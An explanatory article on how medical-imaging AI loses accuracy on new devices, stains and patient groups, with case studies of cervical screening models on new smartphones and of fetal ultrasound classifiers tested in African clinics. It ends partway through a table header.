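# How point-of-care diagnostic AI performs on devices, stains and patients it was not developed on

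## Why a diagnostic model can fail when it moves

Point-of-care diagnostic AI is software that reads medical images at or near the place where a patient receives care, often in a clinic without a radiologist, sonographer or expert microscopist. The image may be an ultrasound sweep, a phone photograph, a blood film under a motorised microscope or an X-ray from a portable machine. Most current systems use deep learning, in which developers feed a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) images whose diagnosis they already know, and adjust the numbers until the output agrees with the diagnoses. The finished model relies on whatever separated sick from healthy patients in those images, which may include features unrelated to disease, such as a marker that one hospital's machine leaves on its films.

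Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it receives in use. Device shift comes from using a different camera, probe, microscope or X-ray machine. Stain shift comes from differences in how laboratories prepare and stain slides. Population shift comes from differences between patient groups, including how common and severe the disease is.

### From image to result

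Pregnancy ultrasound usually uses a curvilinear probe, whose curved face sends out a fan of low-frequency sound that reaches deep structures such as the fetus but loses some fine detail. Malaria is commonly diagnosed from a Giemsa-stained thick film. A technician dries a drop of blood on a glass slide without fixing it, and the watery stain then bursts the red cells and colours the parasites' nuclei red to purple and their cytoplasm blue. Each microscope field holds much more blood than in a thin smear, which helps when parasites are few. In cervical screening, a health worker dabs dilute acetic acid (the acid in vinegar) on the cervix, waits about a minute and takes a photograph. Precancerous tissue tends to turn white for a short time, but so do inflamed tissue and some healthy tissue.

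Software then crops, resizes and standardises the picture. For example, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, resized every photograph of the retina to 224 by 224 pixels without keeping its proportions, then rescaled its colours. The network turns these pixels into a score, which is higher for images that look more like the diseased examples in its training data. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold and reports a positive result if the score is above it. Developers normally set the threshold using images they held back from training, at a level that suits the tool's purpose. A tool that decides who goes on to a better test should miss very few sick people and can tolerate false alarms. Some systems have no threshold, such as a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy in days.

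A change of setting can affect every one of these steps. New patients may have earlier disease, other infections or different anatomy. A new laboratory changes the colour of the slide and the debris on it. The operator affects focus, glare, probe angle and sweep speed. A new device affects sharpness, contrast and field of view, which can also disrupt a cropping step designed for the old framing. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) treats the image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. This separates changes in the patients from changes in the instrument, even when both alter the image in similar ways.

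A diagnostic model's performance can change even when the hardware doesn't. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) sharpened images from a breast X-ray machine already in use to imitate a manufacturer's software update, and the model's balance between missed cancers and false alarms changed immediately.

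### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the relation between image and diagnosis changes. Write X for the image and Y for the diagnosis.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of images, P(X), while the probability of disease given a particular image, P(Y|X), stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic in both groups. Label shift is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y), while the range of images from sick patients stays the same, as does the range from healthy ones. The paper's example is a model developed when prevalence was low and used in a hospital during an outbreak. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, so the same image needs a different answer. This would happen if one cervical screening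 programme counted a woman as diseased based on a specialist's opinion of the photograph and another did so only after a biopsy.

A move to a new site seldom involves only one kind of shift. A new scanner seems like a covariate shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classes it as one. But *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping the assumption that P(Y|X) stays the same, because an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and their link to the outcome. Label shift assumes that the frequency of each disease changes but its appearance does not. This fits diagnosis fairly well, since diseases cause appearances, but it fails if patients at the new site come to the clinic at an earlier stage and their disease looks different.

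The remedy depends on what has changed. If only prevalence has changed, a good estimate of the new prevalence is enough to correct the output. If the definition of disease has changed, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than adjusting the labels or having experts label images again.

### Measures of accuracy

All accuracy figures depend on a reference standard, the measurement or diagnosis against which researchers score the model. The standard might be an expert's reading of the same film, a laboratory test or a biopsy. A weak standard can make a good model look poor, or make a model that repeats the expert's mistakes look better than it is.

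Sensitivity is the share of diseased people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Lowering the threshold flags more people, both sick and healthy, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. At a given threshold, balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and Youden's index is their sum minus one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patients, it can be high even when the system's threshold is badly placed.

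The usual measure for models that estimate a quantity is mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between estimate and reference. If a model overestimates one pregnancy's gestational age by three days and underestimates another's by three days, the mean absolute error is three days, although the signed errors average to zero.

### When only the scores move

Suppose a model's scores follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy people and 2 for diseased people. The developers set the threshold at 1.28, which gives a specificity of 90%. The threshold is 0.72 standard deviations below the diseased mean, so sensitivity is 76%. The difference between a random diseased score and a random healthy one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 92% of the time, which makes the AUROC 0.92.

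Now a clinic buys a new device that adds 0.5 to every score. With the old threshold, specificity drops to 78% and sensitivity rises to 89%. AUROC stays at 0.92 because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of the scores. Raising the threshold to 1.78 restores the original sensitivity and specificity.

The new device might instead blur the detail the model depended on, so that the average score for diseased cases falls from 2 to 1. Diseased and healthy scores then overlap more, and every threshold gives a worse trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than before.

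| Situation | Threshold | Specificity | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original device | 1.28 | 90% | 76% | 0.92 |
| New device adds 0.5 to every score | 1.28 | 78% | 89% | 0.92 |
| Same new device, threshold moved | 1.78 | 90% | 76% | 0.92 |
| Blurring device | 1.28 | 90% | 39% | 0.76 |
| Blurring device, threshold moved | 0.28 | 61% | 76% | 0.76 |

Researchers have recorded both faults in real images. Roschewitz and colleagues set the threshold of a breast cancer model on one maker's X-ray machine, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity, then ran the model on machines from three other makers without retraining it or changing the threshold. AUROC stayed similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially on all three. On one machine, Youden's index was only 0.295 and rose to 0.651 after the researchers realigned the scores. On the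 other two, realignment hardly changed the index (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640), because the shift had raised one of sensitivity and specificity by about as much as it had lowered the other. Similarly, in the worked example the index is 0.66 on the old device and 0.67 on the new one, although false alarms have more than doubled. A study that reports only a combined figure can miss this kind of failure completely.

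One correction maps each score from the new machine to the score at the same percentile on the old one. It needs no diagnoses from the new site, and images from 250 patients were enough in the breast data. It assumes that disease is about equally common in both places. If disease is more common at the new site, higher scores there may reflect more sick people, and the correction would wrongly lower those scores.

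The glaucoma study by Rahman and colleagues is closer to the example of the blurred device. Their networks had an average AUROC of 0.913 on the retinal photographs they were developed for and 0.702 on other public collections. The researchers reset the threshold using diagnosed images from a tenth of each new collection. Specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell to 0.609, and balanced accuracy rose only from 0.616 to 0.639. Shifting the colours of every image towards a common reference improved the ranking, raising the AUROC to 0.755. These collections are small and differ in cropping and labelling as well as colour, so the drop in performance cannot be attributed to the camera alone.

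Resetting the threshold can also recover nearly all the balanced accuracy lost by keeping the original one. In a childhood pneumonia benchmark in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), the original threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 0.787. A threshold matched to the expected prevalence in the new images gave 0.863, and the best possible threshold, chosen using the true labels, gave 0.870.

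A different scanner does not always reduce a model's performance. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested models on CT scans from the same scanner maker as the training data and from a different maker. On a kidney dataset, AUROC fell from 0.819 on the same maker's scans to 0.763 on the other's, a gap about as large as the spread between repeated runs. On two datasets of head and neck cancers, AUROC was about the same for both makers.

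### When the disease becomes rarer

A test can keep the same sensitivity and specificity and still become much less useful where the disease is rarer, because a smaller share of its positive results are correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients. If 20% of them are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value is 69%. If only 2% are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, and its positive predictive value is 16%.

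Test sets tend to hide the effect of low prevalence, because developers load them with diseased cases to get stable estimates of sensitivity. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) ran a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises cancer risk. They scored the 11 entries with 100 normal images for each cancerous one. Several entries separated the classes well, but most had low positive predictive values. At that ratio, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity would produce positive results of which only about 8% were true.

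The best threshold also depends on prevalence. In the bell-curve example, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the prevalence. This is 1.69 when 20% are ill and 2.95 when 2% are. A threshold of 2.95 would miss about five in six ill patients. The formula counts a missed case and a false alarm as equal errors, which rarely suits medicine. Weighting missed cases more heavily lowers both thresholds by the same amount, so the gap between them remains.

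Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, changed the class mix in medical image classification tasks while keeping the images of each class alike. Thresholds tuned on balanced development data did not carry over to the new mix. Correcting the scores with an estimate of local prevalence cut the average penalty for errors by 25% and required no new diagnosed images. AUROC and balanced accuracy do not depend on prevalence, so neither would have revealed the problem. Few developers seem to make this correction. Of 53 publications that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

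The examples above keep sensitivity fixed as prevalence falls, but sensitivity may fall too. When disease is rare because a programme screens people who feel well, cases are often milder, and the model may miss a larger share of them.

### Recalibration, fine-tuning and retraining

Recalibration changes the threshold, or the mapping from score to result, without changing the model. A clinic can do it with a modest set of local images, as tuberculosis programmes do when they set local thresholds for X-ray software. Moving a threshold or stretching the scale of scores keeps patients in the same order, so recalibration cannot raise AUROC. Regulation may limit how often it happens. *RAISE* (2023), a paper on the safety of AI in radiology, notes that rules in some places prohibit fully automatic, continuous recalibration.

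Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a small set of new, usually local, images. Because it changes the model itself, it can improve the ranking, for instance by training the model on parasites in a paler stain. Someone has to diagnose those images first, and the model may get worse on the patients it used to handle well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Retraining starts again with the original data plus the new. It guards better against forgetting, but it requires the original images, good labels and a complete new round of validation.

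Guan and colleagues describe a comparison of five ways to update a clinical prediction model, in which simple recalibration often did as well as more elaborate methods, and another study in which only major shifts called for full retraining. These findings give some reason to try recalibration first. They are weaker evidence for images from a new device, where the model may also have become worse at ranking cases.

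### What different studies can establish

The best way to isolate the cause of a failure is to test a finished model on new images, ideally of the same patients photographed with both devices. Many experiments instead use existing collections, which differ in several respects at once. These collections are also often selective. Castro and colleagues point out that quality control removes poor images, and that a dataset with biopsy results contains only patients who looked suspicious enough for a doctor to order a biopsy. A model can do well on such images and still perform poorly on those from a busy clinic.

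Prospective field trials enrol patients as they arrive, so their results reflect operator performance, unusable images and the true prevalence. They are also expensive, and may include too few diseased patients to estimate sensitivity precisely. When accuracy drops, as specificity did for an automated malaria microscope in new countries, the trial alone may not show whether the cause was the stain, the patients or the staff.

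Multi-country accuracy studies run the same software on many populations and can show how well a single threshold works across them. Comparisons between countries depend on the quality of the reference standard. If one site confirms disease with a more sensitive laboratory test than another, part of the apparent difference in the software's accuracy comes from the tests.

Studies of systems in routine use capture conditions and events that trials tend to exclude, including software updates, broken equipment and patients who never return for the confirmatory test. But clinics seldom check negative results against a reference test, so these studies usually can't show how many sick people the system missed, and it may be impossible to estimate sensitivity.

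Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies that meet set criteria, can estimate how often accuracy falls in external validation, a test on data from places, devices or patients not used in development. They cannot include tests that developers never published. Many also compare only AUROC, so they would have found no fall in accuracy for the device that added 0.5 to every score.

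## Cervical image models tested on a new camera

Cervical cancer usually begins with a lasting infection by human papillomavirus (HPV), a common virus that can turn cells on the cervix precancerous. Treatment at that stage prevents the cancer. Pathologists grade abnormal biopsy tissue as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3, and studies of screening software usually count CIN2 or worse as disease. HPV tests miss few cases, but many low-income countries can't afford them for everyone, and most infected women don't need treatment. Clinics therefore still depend on nurses to dab the cervix with acetic acid and judge it by eye, which people are not very good at. In Tanzania, 486 health workers had only moderate sensitivity when judging enlarged photographs of the cervix, and their experience and training made little difference, according to *Challenging the assumption that experience-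 and training-related factors improve accuracy*.

In *An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images* (2019), Hu, Bell and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute and partner institutions trained a network on cervigrams, which are film photographs of the cervix. The images came from 9,406 women in Guanacaste, Costa Rica, whom researchers had followed for seven years from 1993. The model's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the original human readings of the cervigrams.

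The National Cancer Institute said the approach had "the potential to revolutionize cervical cancer screening", particularly in low-resource settings. The team planned further training on images of women around the world, taken with various cameras, because the cervix looks slightly different in women from different regions, according to a release in Imaging Technology News (2019). Later tests suggest that the camera matters more than the region, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers who ran them conclude.

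### Why the cervigram model did not carry over to phones

The Costa Rican photographs came from a cerviscope, a film camera with a fixed focus and a ring of light that is no longer made. According to *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024), a small team of highly trained nurses took them with a standard angle, light and focus. The women were also fairly alike. HIV is much rarer in Costa Rica than in many African countries, and women with HIV have more precancer and more of the other infections that change how the cervix looks.

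A network works on individual pixels, and each camera leaves its own pattern in them. A phone differs from a cerviscope in its optics, its flash and the software that processes each picture before saving it. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021), from the same programme, explains that a model trained on one device tends to fit that device's patterns and work well only on its images. The paper contrasts this with face recognition, which now works on many cameras, probably because developers could train it on millions of images.

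Some of the loss in performance occurred even without a change of camera. Desai and colleagues describe unpublished results for a two-class model trained on cervigrams from a single study. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the images its developers used to tune it and 0.86 on held-out images from the same study.

The choice of test images mattered too. Another of the programme's two-class models, trained on cervigrams from two studies, easily separated clear precancers from clearly normal cervixes. But its scores spread out and overlapped once the researchers added equivocal images, such as those showing inflammation or a mild HPV infection. These images are common in clinics, and experts also struggle with them. Models trained without an equivocal class gave erratic results on equivocal images, so the programme moved to three classes.

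Software can learn from phone photographs. Xue and Wentzensen (2020), in *A demonstration of automated visual evaluation of cervical images*, trained and tested networks on 7,587 photographs from 3,221 women, all taken with one commercial phone-based system. They split the images at random, so the training and test images came from the same system, and they used the opinion of cancer specialists as the reference standard. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection*, found no decrease in performance with portable devices. This does not show that models transfer between devices, because a model trained on phone images can perform as well as one trained on images from a clinic's microscope even if neither works on the other's images.

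### The test on the Samsung Galaxy J8

The fullest test of transfer started from a model that Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023) developed in *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*. They used 17,013 images from 9,462 women in five studies, taken with cerviscopes and digital single-lens reflex (DSLR) cameras. The model classifies each image as normal, indeterminate, or precancer/cancer.

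Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, ran the unmodified model on 1,669 photographs of 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. Health workers in all six countries took the photographs with a Samsung Galaxy J8, a low-cost phone that had supplied none of the training images. The researchers counted CIN3 or worse as precancer, along with CIN2 in women who had a high-risk type of HPV. They put all the Brazilian women in the precancer class. When a biopsy showed less than CIN2, or there was no result, a local clinician and a National Cancer Institute expert decided between normal and indeterminate. The distinction between those two classes is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and the researchers made it site by site.

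| Training images | Test images | AUROC, normal against the rest | AUROC, precancer against the rest | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerviscope and DSLR | Cerviscope and DSLR, held back | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Cerviscope and DSLR | J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cerviscope, DSLR and J8 from five countries | J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

On the new phone, the model was only slightly better than chance at ranking women with precancer above other women. It classified every photograph as indeterminate or precancer, although 204 of the 580 women were normal. If used to decide which HPV-positive women can safely go home, it would not have cleared any of them.

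New thresholds would have produced some normal results without improving the ranking, as with the blurring device in the earlier bell-curve example.

Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2023) posted an earlier version of the study as a preprint under the same title, and its AUROC figures match those in the journal. The two versions differ slightly on extreme misclassification, meaning a normal woman classed as precancer or the reverse. On the original cameras, the rate was 3.7% in the journal and 3.1% in the preprint.

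### Why the results stayed repeatable

The last column of the table shows how far the model's results differed between photographs of the same woman taken at the same visit. The researchers combined the three class probabilities into one score by counting normal as 0, indeterminate as 1 and precancer as 2, and taking the probability-weighted average. An image with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The 95% limits of agreement show how far apart repeat scores usually fall, so narrower limits mean better repeatability. The limits widened from 0.24 to 0.36 on the J8, which is still narrow on a scale from 0 to 2.

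The same nurse takes both photographs moments apart, with the same phone and lighting. If the new phone raises one score, it raises the other by about the same amount, so the two still agree. A model that gave every woman the same score would be perfectly repeatable but useless. One common measure of poor repeatability is the share of women with one photograph classed as normal and another as precancer. That share had to be zero on the J8, because the model classed no photographs as normal.

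The preprint also credits Monte Carlo dropout, a method in which the software runs each image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the results. The developers had chosen the final model partly for its repeatability. In a comparison on J8 images, after some retraining, a two-class model without dropout had limits of 0.75, while the three-class model with dropout had limits of 0.41.

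Repeat photographs are the cheapest check available to a clinic because they need no biopsy, but they would not have revealed this failure. Only a comparison with diagnosed cases would have done so.

### Retraining with phone images

Ahmed and colleagues then retrained the model on the old images plus a growing number of J8 images, keeping 230 of the 580 women aside for testing. One series added equal numbers of women from the normal, indeterminate and precancer categories, and the other added them in the 2:2:1 ratio used in the original training. In both series the AUROCs rose and then levelled off at around 0.9, but the 2:2:1 series reached that level with fewer precancer cases, which are the hardest to find. The model kept its accuracy on the old cameras throughout, with no catastrophic forgetting.

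The error rates for the 2:2:1 series are less tidy than the AUROCs. This is a selection from the 14 steps with figures:

| Precancer women added | All women added | Images in the wrong class | Extreme misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| 26 | 130 | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| 41 | 205 | 37.8% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 250 | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| 70 | 350 | 27.8% | 6.0% |

The model's ability to rank women levelled off, but its total classification errors were still falling at the last step. Extreme errors show no clear trend. With 230 test women, the gap between 4.8% and 6.0% is about three people.

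The preprint's abstract gives 4.0% extreme misclassification with 26 women added. Those 26 are only the women with precancer, and the 2:2:1 ratio means about 100 others were added with them. The 4.0% comes from a separate run that compared model designs, while the retraining table gives 4.8% for the same step in both versions of the paper. In the run behind the 4.0%, the model classed 8.3% of women with precancer or cancer as normal, and 1.3% of normal women as precancer. Missing precancer or cancer matters more in screening, because those women would go home untreated.

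The plateau near 0.9 may also be too high, because a retrained network could score well by picking up something particular to the Brazilian photographs, such as the lighting in the clinic. Brazil supplied 154 of the 219 women with precancer and nobody in the other two classes, because its researchers photographed only women with confirmed disease who were about to have the tissue removed. The largest training set and the test set together account for all 580 women, so the test set must have held roughly 149 women with precancer, 64 normal women and 17 indeterminate ones. More than half of the 149 were Brazilian. The researchers' map of the model's internal features shows the six countries overlapping, which counts against this concern, but they drew the map using the model before retraining.

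Results from a second group of women give some support to the main finding. Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, tested the National Cancer Institute's software on J8 photographs from a screening programme in Lusaka. The unmodified software's results were nearly random. Retraining it with 20 women from each of the three classes did not fix the problem, but retraining with 40 from each class did. After the larger retraining, two photographs of the same woman fell in the same class 79% of the time.

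The retrained software added useful information, but not enough to rule out precancer or cancer in women at the highest risk. Among women with both HIV and HPV 16, the most dangerous HPV type, 48% had precancer or cancer. The share was 72% among those whose photographs the software classed as precancer and 21% among those classed as normal.

Parham and colleagues estimate that a new site might have to screen several hundred to several thousand women to find 40 per class. Precancer or cancer affected 6.7% of the women in their analysis, so finding 40 cases there would mean screening about 600. Desai and colleagues put precancer at about 1% of women in general, and at that rate it would take about 4,000. Each case also needs a biopsy and a pathologist.

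### Whether the camera matters more than the country

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a new camera lowers the model's performance more than a new country does, and that a clinic does not need to retrain the model if the training set already includes images from its type of camera. Their main evidence is the last row of the first table, for which they trained the model on the old images and on J8 images from every country except Bolivia, then tested it on Bolivian women.

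The model recovered most of its lost performance on precancer, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.82 on the original cameras. At separating normal from the rest, it scored 0.70, much closer to the failed 0.65 than to the original 0.88. Extreme misclassification was 9.1%, more than double the rate on the original cameras. The researchers say the model performed well, which seems generous.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 0.65 and 0.60 cover all six countries, and the paper gives no separate figure for the unmodified model in Bolivia, so the size of the improvement there is unknown. Only 88 Bolivian women took part, 15 of whom had precancer. A standard approximation that treats each woman as one case gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.93 for the 0.79 and about 0.59 to 0.81 for the 0.70, and the second interval includes the failed score.

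The women were also selected in different ways. In Bolivia they had tested positive for HPV. In El Salvador most had too, but the researchers added a random group who had tested negative. In Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand a nurse had already seen something suspicious. These differences are population shift, and they change how hard the task is. A normal cervix in a woman with HPV probably looks less clearly normal than one in a woman without it, which might explain why that measure recovered so little in Bolivia. The labels might also be the cause, since a different local clinician helped to decide what counted as normal in each place.

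The first two rows of the table have the same problem on a larger scale. The camera differs between them, but so do the countries, the reasons for taking the photographs and, for many of the images, the decade. Parham and colleagues conclude that the software needs local images for a new patient population as well as for a new device. This is a broader conclusion than that of Ahmed and colleagues, although the two teams share several members. Their data can't show whether a new population alone would require local images, because the population and the phone were both new in Zambia.

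### Two phones in one Zambian programme

Hu and colleagues' study in Zambia comes closer to isolating the effect of the camera, because the phone changed while the programme, procedures and reference standard stayed the same. They enrolled 8,204 women at eight public clinics between October 2019 and December 2021, and trained a two-class model from scratch on phone photographs. Partway through, the project switched from the Samsung Galaxy J8 to the Samsung Galaxy A21s.

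The model trained only on A21s images had an AUROC of 0.91 on held-out A21s images and 0.79 on J8 images. A model trained only on J8 images scored 0.83 on A21s images. The women photographed with each phone were mostly different people, and the nurses may have become more skilled by the time they used the second phone, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the device. But a drop of 0.12 with the country and clinics unchanged is strong evidence that a change of device alone can seriously reduce performance. Ahmed and colleagues found a drop about twice as large, but their cameras differed much more from the J8 than the A21s does, and their patients differed more too. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the larger drop was due to the cameras and how much to the patients.

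Reusing images from the older J8 phone cut the number of A21s images needed to train the Zambian model by three quarters, but some were still needed. The model reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the A21s with 790 A21s images in training, and the same AUROC with 197 A21s images plus 1,041 from the J8.

At the threshold with the highest Youden's index, the A21s model had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. Hu and colleagues compared this with a World Health Organization analysis of naked-eye inspection, which found a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 87%, with sensitivity in individual studies ranging from 22% to 91%. The model's AUROC was 0.91 among women with HIV, who made up more than half of those enrolled, so on this measure HIV did not reduce its performance. The AUROC was 0.87 among women with HPV, for whom the choice between treating and waiting is hardest.

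These results are internal, since the test women came from the same study as the training women. They are also probably too high, because only women whose cervix looked abnormal to a nurse had a biopsy, and the researchers counted everyone else as free of disease. If the nurse and the software both miss a precancer, the study therefore counts the software's result as correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a follow-up study, which sends every HPV-positive woman for a biopsy, already shows signs of lower sensitivity.

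The Zambian project changed phones in little over two years, and manufacturers replace phone models quickly. If each replacement requires a few hundred new images, many of them with biopsies, a programme would be retraining almost continuously. Ahmed and colleagues suggest settling on one camera. Hu and colleagues suggest a dedicated medical device with fixed hardware and a longer production life, provided that it stays affordable. This would reduce the problem, but the cerviscope was also a dedicated device, and there is now a large archive of its images but nobody can buy the camera. It is unclear whether each new phone will require fewer images as developers train on more kinds of phone.

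### Blurred, badly aimed and unsuitable photographs

Phones in busy clinics also produce worse pictures than cerviscopes did in a research study. Unless it checks the image first, the software returns a result for any image. Desai and colleagues ran a two-class model on images from Nigeria taken with the same kind of phone-based device as its training images. It gave a negative result for a badly blurred image, for one taken at an angle that hid the opening of the cervix, and for one that didn't show a cervix. A mistaken negative result is more dangerous here than a mistaken positive one because the woman is sent home.

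The model can also be wrong when the photograph is sharp. In the same Nigerian set, a polyp covered the part of the cervix where most cancers start, and the model again gave a negative result. In older women this area moves up into the canal, out of the camera's view, so the visible part looks healthy even if there is disease. One such woman had a negative result from the model and a precancer on biopsy. The model can give false positives in some younger women, whose normal red glandular tissue extends onto the outer cervix and can look like disease.

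The published accuracy figures mostly exclude bad photographs. Xue and Wentzensen filtered their images for quality before training and testing. In Zambia people checked the images by hand, and Hu and colleagues kept only women with at least one in-focus A21s photograph. Their analysis covers 5,188 of the 8,204 women, but some of the other 3,016 had only J8 photographs or no biopsy result, so we can't tell from the total how many were excluded because of blur. The AUROC of 0.91 was therefore measured on photographs that a person had already approved.

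A clinic would need the same image-quality filter, preferably an automatic one that prompts the nurse to retake the photograph while the woman is still there. *Ensemble Deep Learning for Cervix Image Selection toward Improving Reliability* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2020) addresses one part of this by combining several networks to separate photographs of a cervix from other images. Detecting blur, glare and a hidden danger area is harder, and Desai and colleagues describe the minimum acceptable quality as an open research question. The filter also has to work on the new phone, and one trained on images from the old phone may suffer from device shift too.

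Leaving the check to staff is also difficult. In *Bringing Cervical Cancer Screening Closer to Women*, a feasibility study in primary care, nurses trained for a month, with about 100 screenings each, but still weren't confident enough to assess the images or decide who needed referral. The study found only 15 confirmed CIN1 lesions, so the nurses had few abnormal cases to learn from. They might still have been able to judge whether a photograph was in focus, which is easier than judging whether it shows disease.

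## Fetal ultrasound models tested on other machines and handheld probes

During a pregnancy scan, a sonographer moves the probe until an agreed cross-section of the fetus, called a standard plane, appears on the screen. The sonographer freezes the picture and places movable markers, called calipers, on the edges of the head, abdomen or thigh bone to measure them. Doctors use the measurements to date the pregnancy and check that the fetus is growing normally. Researchers have trained models to identify the plane and take the measurements, mostly on images from expensive hospital machines.

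Fetal ultrasound models are easier to test on new equipment than the cervical models, because a trained person can identify the plane or trace the skull from the image, without a biopsy. Most of the experiments use still images that a skilled person had already chosen, so they don't test the hard part of scanning, which is finding the plane. Models that read novices' video sweeps try to avoid that step.

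### A Spanish classifier in Denmark and five African countries

Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, trained a network to sort fetal ultrasound images into abdomen, brain, femur (the thigh bone), thorax or other, using images from 1,792 women at two hospitals in Barcelona. They tested it on images from 1,008 women at four Danish centres, and from 25 women each in Egypt, Algeria, Uganda, Ghana and Malawi.

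In Denmark the unmodified model had an average AUROC above 0.95 when it was trained on more than 500 Spanish images. In Africa the results were lower and less consistent, especially when the training set was small. The researchers gave a figure for the unmodified model in only one African country, Algeria, where its AUROC was 0.979 with more than 1,000 training images.

The machines may explain part of this pattern. Five of the six Spanish machines were from GE's Voluson range, as were all the Danish ones. Algeria and Egypt also used Volusons, and Algeria's was an S8, which the Spanish hospitals also had. Malawi used a Mindray machine, Uganda a Siemens and Ghana an Edan. Even so, Sendra-Balcells and colleagues list all five African countries, including Algeria, as places where the Spanish model fell short of the performance they wanted. They describe the Egyptian Voluson as having lower image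 quality than others in the range.

The data can't separate the effect of the machine from the effects of everything else that changed. For example, the Egyptian women were all in the second trimester and the Ugandan women all in the third, and a fetus looks quite different at those stages. *FUSEP* (2026), a collection of early-pregnancy images from three centres with Samsung, Sonoscape and GE machines, attributes the differences between its centres mainly to the machines, along with how much of the image each structure fills. But the centres also had different patients and sonographers, so the effect of the machines can't be isolated there either.

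Sendra-Balcells and colleagues then fine-tuned the last four layers of the Spanish model on images from each African country. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch on only the local images.

| Country | Machine | AUROC, local images only | AUROC, Spanish model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | Mindray DC-N2 | 0.933 | 0.992 |
| Egypt | GE Voluson P8 | 0.908 | 0.988 |
| Algeria | GE Voluson S8 | 0.903 | 0.998 |
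| Uganda | Siemens Acuson X600 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Ghana | Edan DUS 60 | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The third column shows what a clinic could achieve without the Spanish data, so the gap between the two AUROC columns measures the benefit of starting from the Spanish model, not the gain from fine-tuning the unmodified model. In Algeria, where the text allows that comparison, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.998.

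The fine-tuned model reached its best AUROC with images from about four to six local women, far fewer than the 40 women per class that the cervical software needed in Zambia. Training on the Spanish and local images together took eight times as long, and the result depended heavily on the number of Spanish images.

The study also reports recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value), calculated for each plane and then averaged. It charts both by country, but the only value it states is the average recall after fine-tuning, 0.92, with a spread of 0.04. Precision stayed close to that of models trained on the Spanish data.

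These are good results from very little data, but the test sets were very small. Each was half of an African collection, with 12 or 13 women per country and about as many images of each plane, so one more mistake on a plane would lower its recall by about 8 percentage points. Uganda and Ghana had no images of the thorax, the plane that models without fine-tuning most often got wrong, so the high figures for those two countries partly reflect an easier task.

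None of the African collections had images in the "other" category, so the researchers used Spanish ones. Every fine-tuning image from the local machine therefore showed a standard plane. A network could learn from this that images that look like the local machine's are never "other", which would raise its score without improving its ability to recognise anatomy. In a clinic, where many frames show no standard plane, it would then do harm by labelling those frames as standard planes.

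### Newer models on the same African images

Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026), in *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, trained seven networks on the Spanish images and tested them on 450 images from the African collection, with no local images in training. Four of the networks were ultrasound foundation models, which their developers had already trained on large and varied sets of ultrasound images. The team trained each network in two ways, once by adjusting the whole network and once by freezing it and training only a final layer on top.

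| Network and training | Recall, Spain | Recall, Africa | Precision, Spain | Precision, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
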